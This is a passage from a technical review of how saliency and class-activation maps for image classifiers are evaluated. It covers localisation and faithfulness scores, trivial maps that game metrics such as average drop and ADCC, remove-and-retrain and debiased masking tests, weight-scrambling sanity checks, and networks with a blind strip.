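| Extremal perturbation | 44.2 | 66.6 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 38.1 |
| Opti-CAM | 49.2 | 64.8 | 59.4 | 30.5 | 1.5 |

Opti-CAM scores 7.0 points lower than Grad-CAM on box accuracy and 10.4 points lower in the pointing game. Extremal perturbation shows the opposite pattern on two measures, with the highest mass share but by far the worst average drop.

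The localisation scores also differ in how they rank methods. Opti-CAM has a slightly lower localisation error than Grad-CAM, but its box accuracy is worse. The two measures must use differently drawn boxes, because otherwise each method's error and accuracy would add up to 100%. A map that highlights almost every pixel equally had the lowest localisation error, at 54.0%, which suggests that large boxes score well on this measure.

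Mass share shows more clearly how little Opti-CAM's maps favour the object. They have 30.5% of their mass in the object box, compared with 28.5% for the nearly uniform map. One reason is that the surroundings help the classifier, as the object-box study suggests. Another is that the search doesn't penalise highlighting too much, so a region that adds almost nothing to the class score can stay bright. Opti-CAM's low localisation scores therefore don't mean that the search failed, and its maps can score high on recognition while highlighting regions the classifier didn't need.

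A method can also score well on localisation but not on faithfulness. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) combines Grad-CAM maps from all the convolutional layers after limiting extreme values. On the everyday photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, its maps had the best scores for both localisation and faithfulness among the methods compared. On medical pictures of polyps, they still had the best localisation scores but did less well on insertion and deletion. In the brain MRI study, changing the training instead of the map clearly improved localisation but not faithfulness. Winsor-CAM's localisation result is modest even on the photographs. With DenseNet-121, its average IoU was 46.8%, against 39.0% for Grad-CAM. In the earlier *SVD-Fusion CAM* experiments on the same collection, highlighting the whole picture would have given 44.4%.

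### One map for many classifiers

If a single classifier uses only part of the evidence, a map of everything any classifier could use might locate objects better. *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) gives an extreme example in which every picture consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another only the right, and both are equally accurate. A faithful map for either classifier covers only one copy, but a map of all the useful evidence covers both.

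Żołna and colleagues train a separate network to produce masks $m(x)$. Instead of testing the masks on one classifier, they look for masks that work against many:

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_m \; \mathbb{E}_f \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( H\big(f((1 - m(x_n)) \odot x_n)\big) - \lambda \lVert m(x_n) \rVert_1 \Big) \right].$$

The classifier $f$ sees each picture without its highlighted pixels. The entropy $H$ is high when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes, which means that it has no idea what the picture shows. The last term penalises large masks, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ is an average over classifiers. In practice, training repeats three steps:

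1. Hide the pixels that the current masks highlight, and train the classifier a little further on both the masked and the original pictures.
2. Add the updated classifier to a stored set of earlier versions.
3. Pick one version at random and adjust the masking network to make that version less certain.

If the masks hide only the duck's head, the classifier learns to recognise the body, so the masks then have to cover the body too. With this training, Żołna and colleagues got a localisation error of 36.1% on ImageNet, compared with 53.5% when they trained the same masking network against one fixed classifier.

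Not all of this improvement comes from finding more evidence. Like adversarial examples, the masks for the fixed classifier worked partly by creating odd patterns that caused errors, while leaving much of the object visible. When Żołna and colleagues filled the holes using the surrounding pixels, many classifiers could recognise the objects again, which did not happen with the new masks.

The new masks also worked on unfamiliar classes. After training on 800 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the method had errors of 37.9% to 40.0% on three groups of unseen classes and 37.4% to 38.0% on the groups it had seen. This is useful for finding objects, but it suggests that the maps depend little on how any particular classifier recognises a class.

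Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, repeated the comparison with more careful tuning. Masks trained against many classifiers still localised better, but by a smaller margin, with an error of 33.2% compared with 36.1% for masks trained against a fixed classifier. The order reversed on the saliency metric, Dabkowski and Gal's recognition score for cropped pictures, where lower is better. Masks trained against a fixed classifier scored 0.04, and those trained against many scored 0.11.

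The difference on the saliency metric is small and may be due to mask size, since the metric penalises large crops. The average pixel value was 46.4% in the masks trained against many classifiers and 37.8% in the others. The stronger argument, made by Phang and colleagues, is that the two kinds of training address different notions of saliency, and that maps trained against many classifiers may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

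Żołna and colleagues give medicine as a case where the broader map is the right one, because a doctor may want to see every part of an image that could affect the diagnosis. But someone checking a particular classifier needs to know which parts that classifier relies on. In the horse photographs with the copyright tag, a map of all usable evidence should cover both the horse and the tag, so it would look the same for the classifier that relied on the tag and for the network that didn't.

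Such maps should therefore also include any background that some classifier could use as evidence, such as a pond. Localisation improved anyway, which fits with Xiao and colleagues' finding that networks recognise ImageNet pictures much better from the object than from the background.

### A second head for the map

If one set of weights can't serve both purposes, a network could use separate ones, as Oh and Noh proposed in *Beyond Softmax* (2025). They start from the weakness that the altered duck network exposed, which is that with softmax, a heatmap can change while every probability stays the same. They add that subtracting a large enough amount from every weight can turn positive contributions negative, so that the highlighted regions disappear from the map.

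They copy the classification head of a trained network and leave the original head and the feature maps fixed. The new head uses a sigmoid, $s_k = 1/(1 + e^{-S_k})$, which turns each logit into a probability without looking at the other classes. Each class becomes a separate yes-or-no question, and adding a constant to every logit now changes the answers. For a picture of class $y$ and a total of $C$ classes, the loss is

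$$L = -\left[ \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right) \log s_y + \frac{1}{C} \sum_{k \neq y} \log(1 - s_k) \right].$$

The factors stop the many "no" answers from outweighing the single "yes". With 1,000 classes, the factor is 0.999 for the "yes" and 0.001 for each of the 999 "no" answers, so the "no" factors also add up to 0.999. After training, the original head still chooses the class, so accuracy can't change. The new head supplies the weights for the map, and Oh and Noh keep only the positive ones.

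The share of ImageNet pictures with a good box, given the class, changed as follows:

| Network | Map | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CAM | 59.54% | 59.57% |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 49.02% | 59.43% |
| ResNet-50 | CAM | 60.80% | 62.68% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 55.28% | 53.61% |
| InceptionV3 | CAM | 57.69% | 60.12% |
| InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM | 46.35% | 45.18% |

The new head improved CAM's localisation scores slightly on two of the networks. It improved Grad-CAM's a great deal on one network but worsened them a little on the other two. Recognition scores mostly improved by more. With ResNet-50, CAM's average drop fell from 44.17% to 13.86% on the bird species and from 48.86% to 3.77% on a collection of car models. Localisation and recognition scores can therefore improve together, although Oh and Noh measured them on different collections. They describe the exceptions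 as minor, but with VGG-16 on the cars, CAM's average drop worsened from 31.45% to 43.58%.

The main difficulty is that the new head is a different classifier. It shares the original head's feature maps, but it has its own weights and is trained for a different task. In the duck network, the original head distinguishes a duck from a hen entirely by the water. A new head trained to detect ducks in a collection that also includes fire engines and lighthouses might give the bird a large weight, because most of the other pictures contain no bird. Its map would then fall mainly on the bird. That map would be faithful to the new head, but it would not show that the original head still relies on the water to distinguish ducks from hens.

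## How far the automatic scores can be trusted

One way to check a score is to compute it for a map that explains nothing. Poppi and colleagues built such a map, Fake-CAM. Whatever the picture or the classifier, it is 1 everywhere except in the top-left cell of its grid, where it is 0, so using it as a mask hides only that corner. Yet its average drop on ResNet-50 was 0.38%, better than that of any real method they tested. The best of those, Score-CAM, had an average drop of 8.61%, and Grad-CAM had 32.99%.

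Average drop does not penalise keeping too much, so a mask that hides nothing gets a perfect score. Fake-CAM also had the highest average increase, at 47.54%, because darkening a corner slightly raises the class probability on nearly half of the pictures.

Zhang, Torres and colleagues included Fake-CAM in their Opti-CAM experiments. It is the nearly uniform map that had the lowest localisation error there. These are more of its results for ResNet-50, in percent:

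| Score | Fake-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop (lower is better) | 0.8 | 12.2 |
| Average increase (higher is better) | 46.0 | 44.4 |
| Average gain (higher is better) | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 28.1 | 14.7 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 99.8 | 69.8 |
| Mass share (higher is better) | 28.5 | 33.3 |

Fake-CAM's 99.8% in the pointing game must come from ties. Its map has its highest value almost everywhere, including on nearly every object, so it scores a hit if one tied pixel on the object is enough. A tied pixel picked at random would hit the object only about 28.5% of the time, which is Fake-CAM's mass share. Localisation scores can therefore be gamed as easily as recognition scores, though a stricter rule for ties would fix this case.

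Average gain exposes Fake-CAM because Fake-CAM raises the probability only very slightly. Insertion and deletion also expose it, because they need a ranking of the pixels, which a map full of ties doesn't provide. *SVD-Fusion CAM* avoids the problem by leaving out average drop and average increase.

### ADCC and the half-bright picture

Poppi and colleagues' own remedy was to combine average drop with two other measures. Coherency tests whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the masked picture. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights everything has a complexity of 1. With all three as fractions, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

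$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}.$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low whenever one of its parts is low. Fake-CAM has perfect coherency and almost no average drop, but its complexity is nearly 1, so its ADCC is 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 100. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scores 75.27 and Score-CAM scores 78.14.

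*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) got past this defence with a small change. It tested HalfCAM, a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Those two pixels ensure that rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 changes nothing. As a mask, HalfCAM halves the picture's brightness, which classifiers tolerate well. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency should be perfect because the map never changes. If the class probability did not fall at all, the ADCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 75 out of 100, practically the same as Grad-CAM's. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, HalfCAM's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods.

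### When the damage is in the masking

Real maps hide much more of the picture than Fake-CAM does, so Arras and colleagues' objection to tests that hide pixels applies here too. The classifier's confidence may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the evidence has gone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that had scored 76.68% on the original pictures scored 0.5% on these. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged in the same way scored 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the first network couldn't use it.

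Masking can even reverse the result of a test. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023) blacked out small squares of ImageNet pictures until nothing was left, and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole process. Accuracy was 34.0% when they removed the most important squares first, as ranked by existing saliency maps, and 18.1% when they removed squares at random. The random order would therefore have scored better in a deletion test, where lower accuracy counts as better. They attribute the lower accuracy under random removal to the scattered black squares, which look like a maze or a crossword, both ImageNet classes.

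### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed to retrain the network every time. Their test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), has three steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each picture, say the top half, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures.

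The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so a large fall in its accuracy suggests that the map had marked pixels that mattered. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, with the useless features first, and removed features in that order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features had been removed.

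On photographs, the popular methods of plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random, and often did worse. Guided backpropagation had helped people most to tell happy faces from angry ones. Two methods that combine maps from noisy copies of the picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

Retraining takes an enormous amount of computing. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 networks in all. They also acknowledge a deeper problem, that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. Suppose a map correctly shows that the duck network relies on water. If we blank out the ponds and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise ducks by their beaks. Accuracy may hardly fall, and the correct map then gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy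 to drop sharply once the last of several interchangeable cues has gone, so they test several levels of removal. But that drop would show only that the cues were useful, not which of them the original network had used.

### Filling the holes from their neighbours

Retraining also lets the new network use the location of the removed pixels as a clue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task in which the network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so the test removes it and leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a poor score.

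One test of how much the outlines of removed pixels reveal used CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. A network trained on masks that showed only where pixels had been removed reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

Their solution is to make the holes hard to see. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, in which the four direct neighbours count twice as much as the four diagonal ones:

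$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of diagonal neighbours}).$$

If some neighbours are missing too, the equations have to be solved together. Adding a little random noise then hides the regular pattern. The resulting test, which Rong and colleagues call remove and debias (ROAD), needs no retraining. Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

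The filling also made the results more consistent. A test can remove the most important pixels first, which should hurt accuracy, or the least important first, which should not. With a fixed colour and retraining, these two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods (rank correlation −0.01). One version of SmoothGrad ranked best of four related methods in one order and worst in the other. With the filling, the correlation rose to 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. This is an improvement, but the rankings could still be wrong where they agree.

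ROAD could underrate a map that correctly highlights the background, though Rong and colleagues did not test this. The method fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, so if we remove a patch from the middle of a pond, it is replaced with something that looks like water. The cue therefore survives until most of the pond has gone, whereas filling in a removed beak from the pixels around it does not restore the beak.

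ROAR and ROAD scores also depend on the shape of the removed regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels that ignore the classifier. On pictures of 200 bird species, a retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28.2% when the same number were removed as a single random rectangle. This is because a large hole can remove the whole bird, while scattered holes leave most of the content recognisable.

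Blurring a map can therefore raise its score. Song and colleagues smoothed the maps from several methods without using the picture or the classifier, so the smoothing could not add any information about how the classifier works. The smoothed maps scored better in 76 of 81 comparisons using ROAR and 78 of 81 using ROAD. Grad-CAM maps were an exception, probably because they are already coarse. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may be due to the shape of the removed areas.

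### Masking inside the network

Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, layer masking, tries to stop the network from processing the hidden area by carrying the mask through the network along with the picture. Before each convolutional layer, it empties the hidden area and fills a narrow band along its edge with averages of the neighbouring values, so that the filters don't react to a sharp border. The final averaging step then uses only the visible cells. Without retraining, a ResNet-50 still had an accuracy above 70% with half of its picture missing in small squares. With layer masking, removing important squares also hurt accuracy more than removing random ones, as it should.

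One test measured how much a mask's outline reveals by hiding the labelled object exactly, which leaves a hole in the shape of sunglasses, for example. A comparison mask, made by cutting the original into quarters and moving each one to the opposite corner, hides the same area but loses the object's shape. With black or grey masks, the network did relatively well on sunglasses and obelisks when the hole had the right shape, so the outline revealed the object. Overall, the network relied least on the outline with layer masking.

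The colour of the mask can mislead a classifier as well. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out a prairie grouse, the network often classified the image as a black grouse. The black fill in the object-box study may have affected VGG-16 similarly.

Layer masking has drawbacks too. It requires rewriting every layer of the network, and it needs a mask of ones and zeros, so it can't score the soft masks that average drop uses. It also changes the network's computation, though less than retraining does. The alternatives are no better. Training with grey patches makes a network tolerate grey holes, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found that such a network still used the hole's outline for some classes. A program that fills the hole with realistic content may redraw the feature that was removed, such as a dog's snout.

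### Four ways to hide part of a breast scan

The choice of mask is not a technicality, as a study of breast MRI scans shows. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven saliency methods on a transformer that sorts scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran the deletion test with four kinds of masking: black, white, the lowest brightness in the scan, and attention masking, which removes patches from the transformer's computation much as layer masking does for a CNN. These are some of the areas under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

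| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black masking, all the methods look about as good as a random order, because black patches sharply reduce the classifier's confidence wherever they are. With attention masking, the same maps are clearly better than random. A researcher who used only black masking might have concluded that the maps were meaningless.

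Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods changes. The change at the top is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the differences between Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are well within the margins of error. The test set had only 116 scans, and the classifier was right on 57% of them. Poolpol and colleagues rightly reply that a map should be faithful to a poor classifier too, but a better classifier might still rank the methods differently.

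Grad-CAM explains one class, whereas plain attention maps are the same for every class. Poolpol and colleagues also averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes, which raised the area under the deletion curve from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 of a random order. Plain attention rollout scored 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in this test therefore came from its maps being specific to one class.

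Researchers are starting to allow for these effects. *MambaLIFT* (2026) repeats its main test with blurred patches in place of the average colour, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. Averaging is sensible but can't remove an error that all the replacements share, such as one caused by a revealing outline. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) argues that such choices differ so much between studies that nobody can reliably compare methods across papers.

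### Shapes with a known answer

None of these experiments can show which score is right. To find out, Domeniconi and colleagues generated pictures in which only the object indicates the class, as Arras and colleagues had done. Each picture shows a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small. All six classes have the same mix of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training, so the background gives no clue to the class.

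They trained four networks: two older CNNs (ResNet18 and VGG11), a newer CNN (ConvNeXt-Tiny) and a transformer (Swin-Tiny). All four reached about 99% accuracy, which they could only have done by using the shapes. The known answer for each picture is the set of pixels in the shape.

Domeniconi and colleagues then ran ten explanation methods and measured how closely each map matched the known answer and how well each automatic score correlated with this match. Five were CAM methods, including Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, and the other five included LIME and integrated gradients. Average drop had the lowest correlation. It also had the lowest on FunnyBirds, a collection of artificial birds in which researchers can remove a beak or a wing and record how the classifier's output changes.

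They propose a new score, ARCC, which replaces average drop in the ADCC formula with ROAD:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}.$$

ROAD here is the classifier's confidence after removing the least important pixels minus its confidence after removing the most important ones, averaged over four amounts of removal. A constant map such as HalfCAM ranks no pixel above another, so its ROAD should be close to zero, and its ARCC is low as expected. ARCC's other two terms depend on the map's values as well as their order. When Domeniconi and colleagues brightened the weak areas of one Grad-CAM++ map without changing the ranking, ROAD stayed at 0.71 but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

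ARCC tracked the known answer best on the shapes, while on FunnyBirds it was level with ROAD alone. The shapes result needs some caution because the correct maps are compact, which favours any score that penalises large maps. The known answer is also right only if the network uses the whole shape, and one corner might be enough to rule out a circle. The paper's formula for average drop divides by the probability on the masked picture, whereas the usual formula divides by the probability on the full one. If the experiments used the paper's formula, a few masked pictures with probabilities near zero could have made average drop look worse than it is.

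The main limitation is that the experiment can't show how any of the scores treats background that the classifier really uses, because Domeniconi and colleagues removed the link between object and background, which causes localisation and recognition scores to disagree. A map that covers scenery is wrong on the shapes, so average drop's failure to penalise it there is a flaw, but the same map may be right on a photograph of a duck if the classifier uses the scenery.

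Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the label in the data, and the features that influence the model. The two should coincide on the shapes, but they do not for the duck network. A fairer test would use pictures in which the background is sometimes the right answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe a suitable existing collection, made by pasting objects onto scenes and labelling each picture for both object and scene. A network should need the background if it was trained on the scene labels, and the object if it was trained on the object labels.

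ARCC might do badly on such pictures. Suppose the object covers 20% of the picture and a map correctly highlights all the scenery around it. The map's complexity is 0.8, so even with perfect coherency and ROAD scores, its ARCC would be 3/(1 + 5 + 1), or 0.43. For the network that names objects, an equally correct map of the object could reach 0.92.

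## Whether a convincing map shows what the classifier did

A heatmap that covers the duck looks right, and most people would take it as a sign that the classifier recognised the duck itself. How good a sign it is depends on where the map would have fallen if the classifier had relied on the pond. If it would then have covered the pond, finding it on the duck tells us a lot. If it would have covered the duck anyway, it tells us nothing. In the form of Bayes' rule:

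$$\frac{P(\text{used duck} \mid \text{map on duck})}{P(\text{used pond} \mid \text{map on duck})} = \frac{P(\text{map on duck} \mid \text{used duck})}{P(\text{map on duck} \mid \text{used pond})} \times \frac{P(\text{used duck})}{P(\text{used pond})}.$$

A plausible map is evidence of faithfulness only if the first fraction on the right is greater than 1. Feature CAM's edge drawing is the same for every classifier, so for that drawing the fraction is exactly 1.

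### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether popular saliency methods share this weakness. They computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. In the main version, they replaced the weights one layer at a time, from the output to the input, until none of the learned weights remained. They used InceptionV3 on ImageNet images and smaller networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

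The plain gradient and Grad-CAM gave different maps after scrambling. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map even when every layer was random, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Such maps can't help anyone find a fault in a network, since they look almost the same for a network that has learned nothing. Yet guided backpropagation was the best method for helping people tell happy faces from angry ones.

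In integrated gradients maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape stayed visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the values changed, so pixels that had counted for the class could now count against it. The shape survives because the method roughly multiplies each pixel's brightness by a gradient. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random numbers and could still see the pictures' structure. When digits are shown on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so they stay zero whatever the gradient is.

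They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which had nothing to do with what the pictures showed. These networks therefore could only guess on new pictures, though they memorised more than 95% of their training pictures. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat too, but they still marked most of a digit as evidence for its label, and a person could easily have accepted them.

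Grad-CAM's success depends partly on how one compares the maps. Its maps for InceptionV3 stayed about as similar after scrambling as those from guided backpropagation when compared using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. This may be because any two smooth blobs look rather alike.

### When an unchanged map could be correct

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a good method may fail the test because of the pictures used. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, and a typical ImageNet photograph has one object in the middle. Even a random network may respond mostly to the digit or object. The correct maps for the trained and the random network would then be similar, and the test would count that similarity as a failure.

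They treat the task as a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison, because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures researchers test it on. Their remedy is to average over several tasks $t$ that the same picture $x$ could belong to:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( E(x; f_t) - E(x; f_0) \big)\, P(t \mid x).$$

Here $E$ is the saliency map, $f_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $f_0$ is a random network. If $\Lambda(x)$ is far from zero, training affects the map.

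In one new task, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group of classes. The trained network's maps covered the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both objects. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both showed this difference, so both methods pass the redesigned test.

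The result refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is always independent of the network, although Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye on a few examples. When an ordinary photograph has a single object in the middle, a viewer still can't tell from the method's map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

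Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that the scrambling test and recognition scores disagree. Guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient methods when they scrambled the weights, but clearly better when they blurred parts of the picture and recorded the effect on the classifier. One reason is that the scrambling test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

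$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradient maps are noisy and benefit from this.

Their other reason is that scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to smooth grass or the surface of a lake, no later layer can use those areas, and a faithful map should leave them dark both before and after the scrambling. In a ResNet-34, scrambling a single layer often changed the class scores only moderately, because the network has connections that bypass each layer. A faithful map should then change only moderately too.

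Both points are good reasons not to rank methods by this test. (Five of the six researchers had also worked on the study of horses and copyright tags, which used LRP, so they had some stake in the question.) But the argument about intact lower layers can't explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues scrambled every layer.

Researchers have since kept the test but adjusted it. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still scrambles the whole network but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the test necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a person's task.

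### The same test on transformers

Some newer methods for vision transformers pass this test easily. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) scrambled the attention layers of a small transformer, which destroyed its maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports large changes for a transformer with a built-in explanation. In both cases, the researchers were testing their own method.

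*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the measure of similarity matters. After complete scrambling, the network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means that two maps are the same apart from their overall brightness. But the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original top tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity just because both are fairly even.

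Two other methods, RISE and a version of gradient attention rollout, had cosine similarities of almost 1, although their rankings of the patches also got worse. Both had scored well when the researchers hid parts of the picture, and *qZACH-ViT* recommends treating those scores with caution. Gradient attention rollout was also among the best methods on Poolpol and colleagues' breast scans.

Larger networks don't seem to solve the problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that localisation did not improve steadily with network size. In two separate checks, it scrambled ten randomly chosen layers or shuffled the pixels of the test pictures, but each run used only 32 pictures.

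### A network with a blind strip

A map that passes the scrambling test depends on the network, but it may still highlight the wrong region. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that can't use the bottom of the picture and found that most class activation methods, including Grad-CAM, highlight that part anyway.

This happens because these methods give each feature map a single weight for the whole picture, even when the next layer treats positions differently. Suppose the 3 by 3 duck grid feeds into a layer with a separate weight for each cell, 1 in the top two rows and 0 in the bottom row. One duck is in the centre cell and another is in the cell below it, each with a value of 4 in the "bird" feature map. The class score is 4, all of it from the upper duck. The gradient is 1 in six cells and 0 in three, so its average is 2/3.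 Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 2/3 and gives both ducks the same value, 8/3, so half of the map is on a duck that can't affect the score.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about a simple network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block, and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, and all the other weights are random with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value $L_{ij}$ in any cell, including those in the unused half, satisfies

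$$\mathbb{E}[L_{ij}] \;\geq\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}} \sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\; \frac{\tau^2}{hw}\, \lVert m \rVert_2,$$

where $V$ is the number of filters, $h$ by $w$ is the size of the grid before pooling and $h'$ by $w'$ its size afterwards. The patch of the picture beneath the cell is $m$, and $\lVert m \rVert_2$ is zero only if the patch is completely black. The map is therefore positive on average wherever there is anything to see.

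The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. With random weights, positive and negative values are equally likely, so the expected value before the ReLU is zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem also describes only an untrained network. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau name this as its main limitation in both the original paper and a 2025 conference summary, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*.

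The experiment with a trained network is more convincing. The researchers changed VGG-16 so that its first fully connected layer ignores the lower 9 of the 14 rows in the last grid. Each cell in the upper rows depends on a wide area of the picture, so pixels well below the middle can still affect the output. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, have no influence. After training on ImageNet, the network was almost as accurate as an unrestricted version (66.5% compared with 71.5%).

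They then made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species in the blind strip. For one set they spliced photographs together, and for the other they used an image generator. For each map $M$ they computed

$$\mu = 100 \times \frac{\lVert M_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert M \rVert_2},$$

which should be zero. A uniform map would score about 49.

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated pictures |
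|---|---|---|
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The measure takes square roots, which makes the error look larger than it is. A map with Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 has only about 5% of its summed squares in the strip. But a viewer would still see a second animal highlighted and could not tell that it had no effect on the network's output. Researchers in other studies have trained networks to produce misleading maps, but nobody had trained this one to do so.

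Opti-CAM probably does badly because its search doesn't penalise bright regions that add nothing to the class score.

HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average, so it gives the lower nine rows exactly zero. Once enlarged, its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, including a large area that the network does see. The zeros are correct for the cells but not for all the pixels beneath them, because cells don't simply represent those pixels.

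These results apply to networks such as VGG-16, whose later layers treat positions differently. Other networks, such as ResNet-50, have the simple ending that class activation maps need. In those networks the gradient is the same in every cell, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map.

### A sofa by the lake

*Lost in Context* (Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an ordinary ResNet-50. The picture shows a sofa, but the network predicts labels that match the surroundings, such as "lakeside" and "coast". The Grad-CAM map for the top prediction still highlights the sofa, so anyone who saw only the map would think the prediction was based mainly on the sofa.

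One striking example can't show that the map is wrong. Perhaps the sofa's shape raised the score for "lakeside", as a bench or a boat might. We could find out by hiding the sofa and checking whether the score falls.

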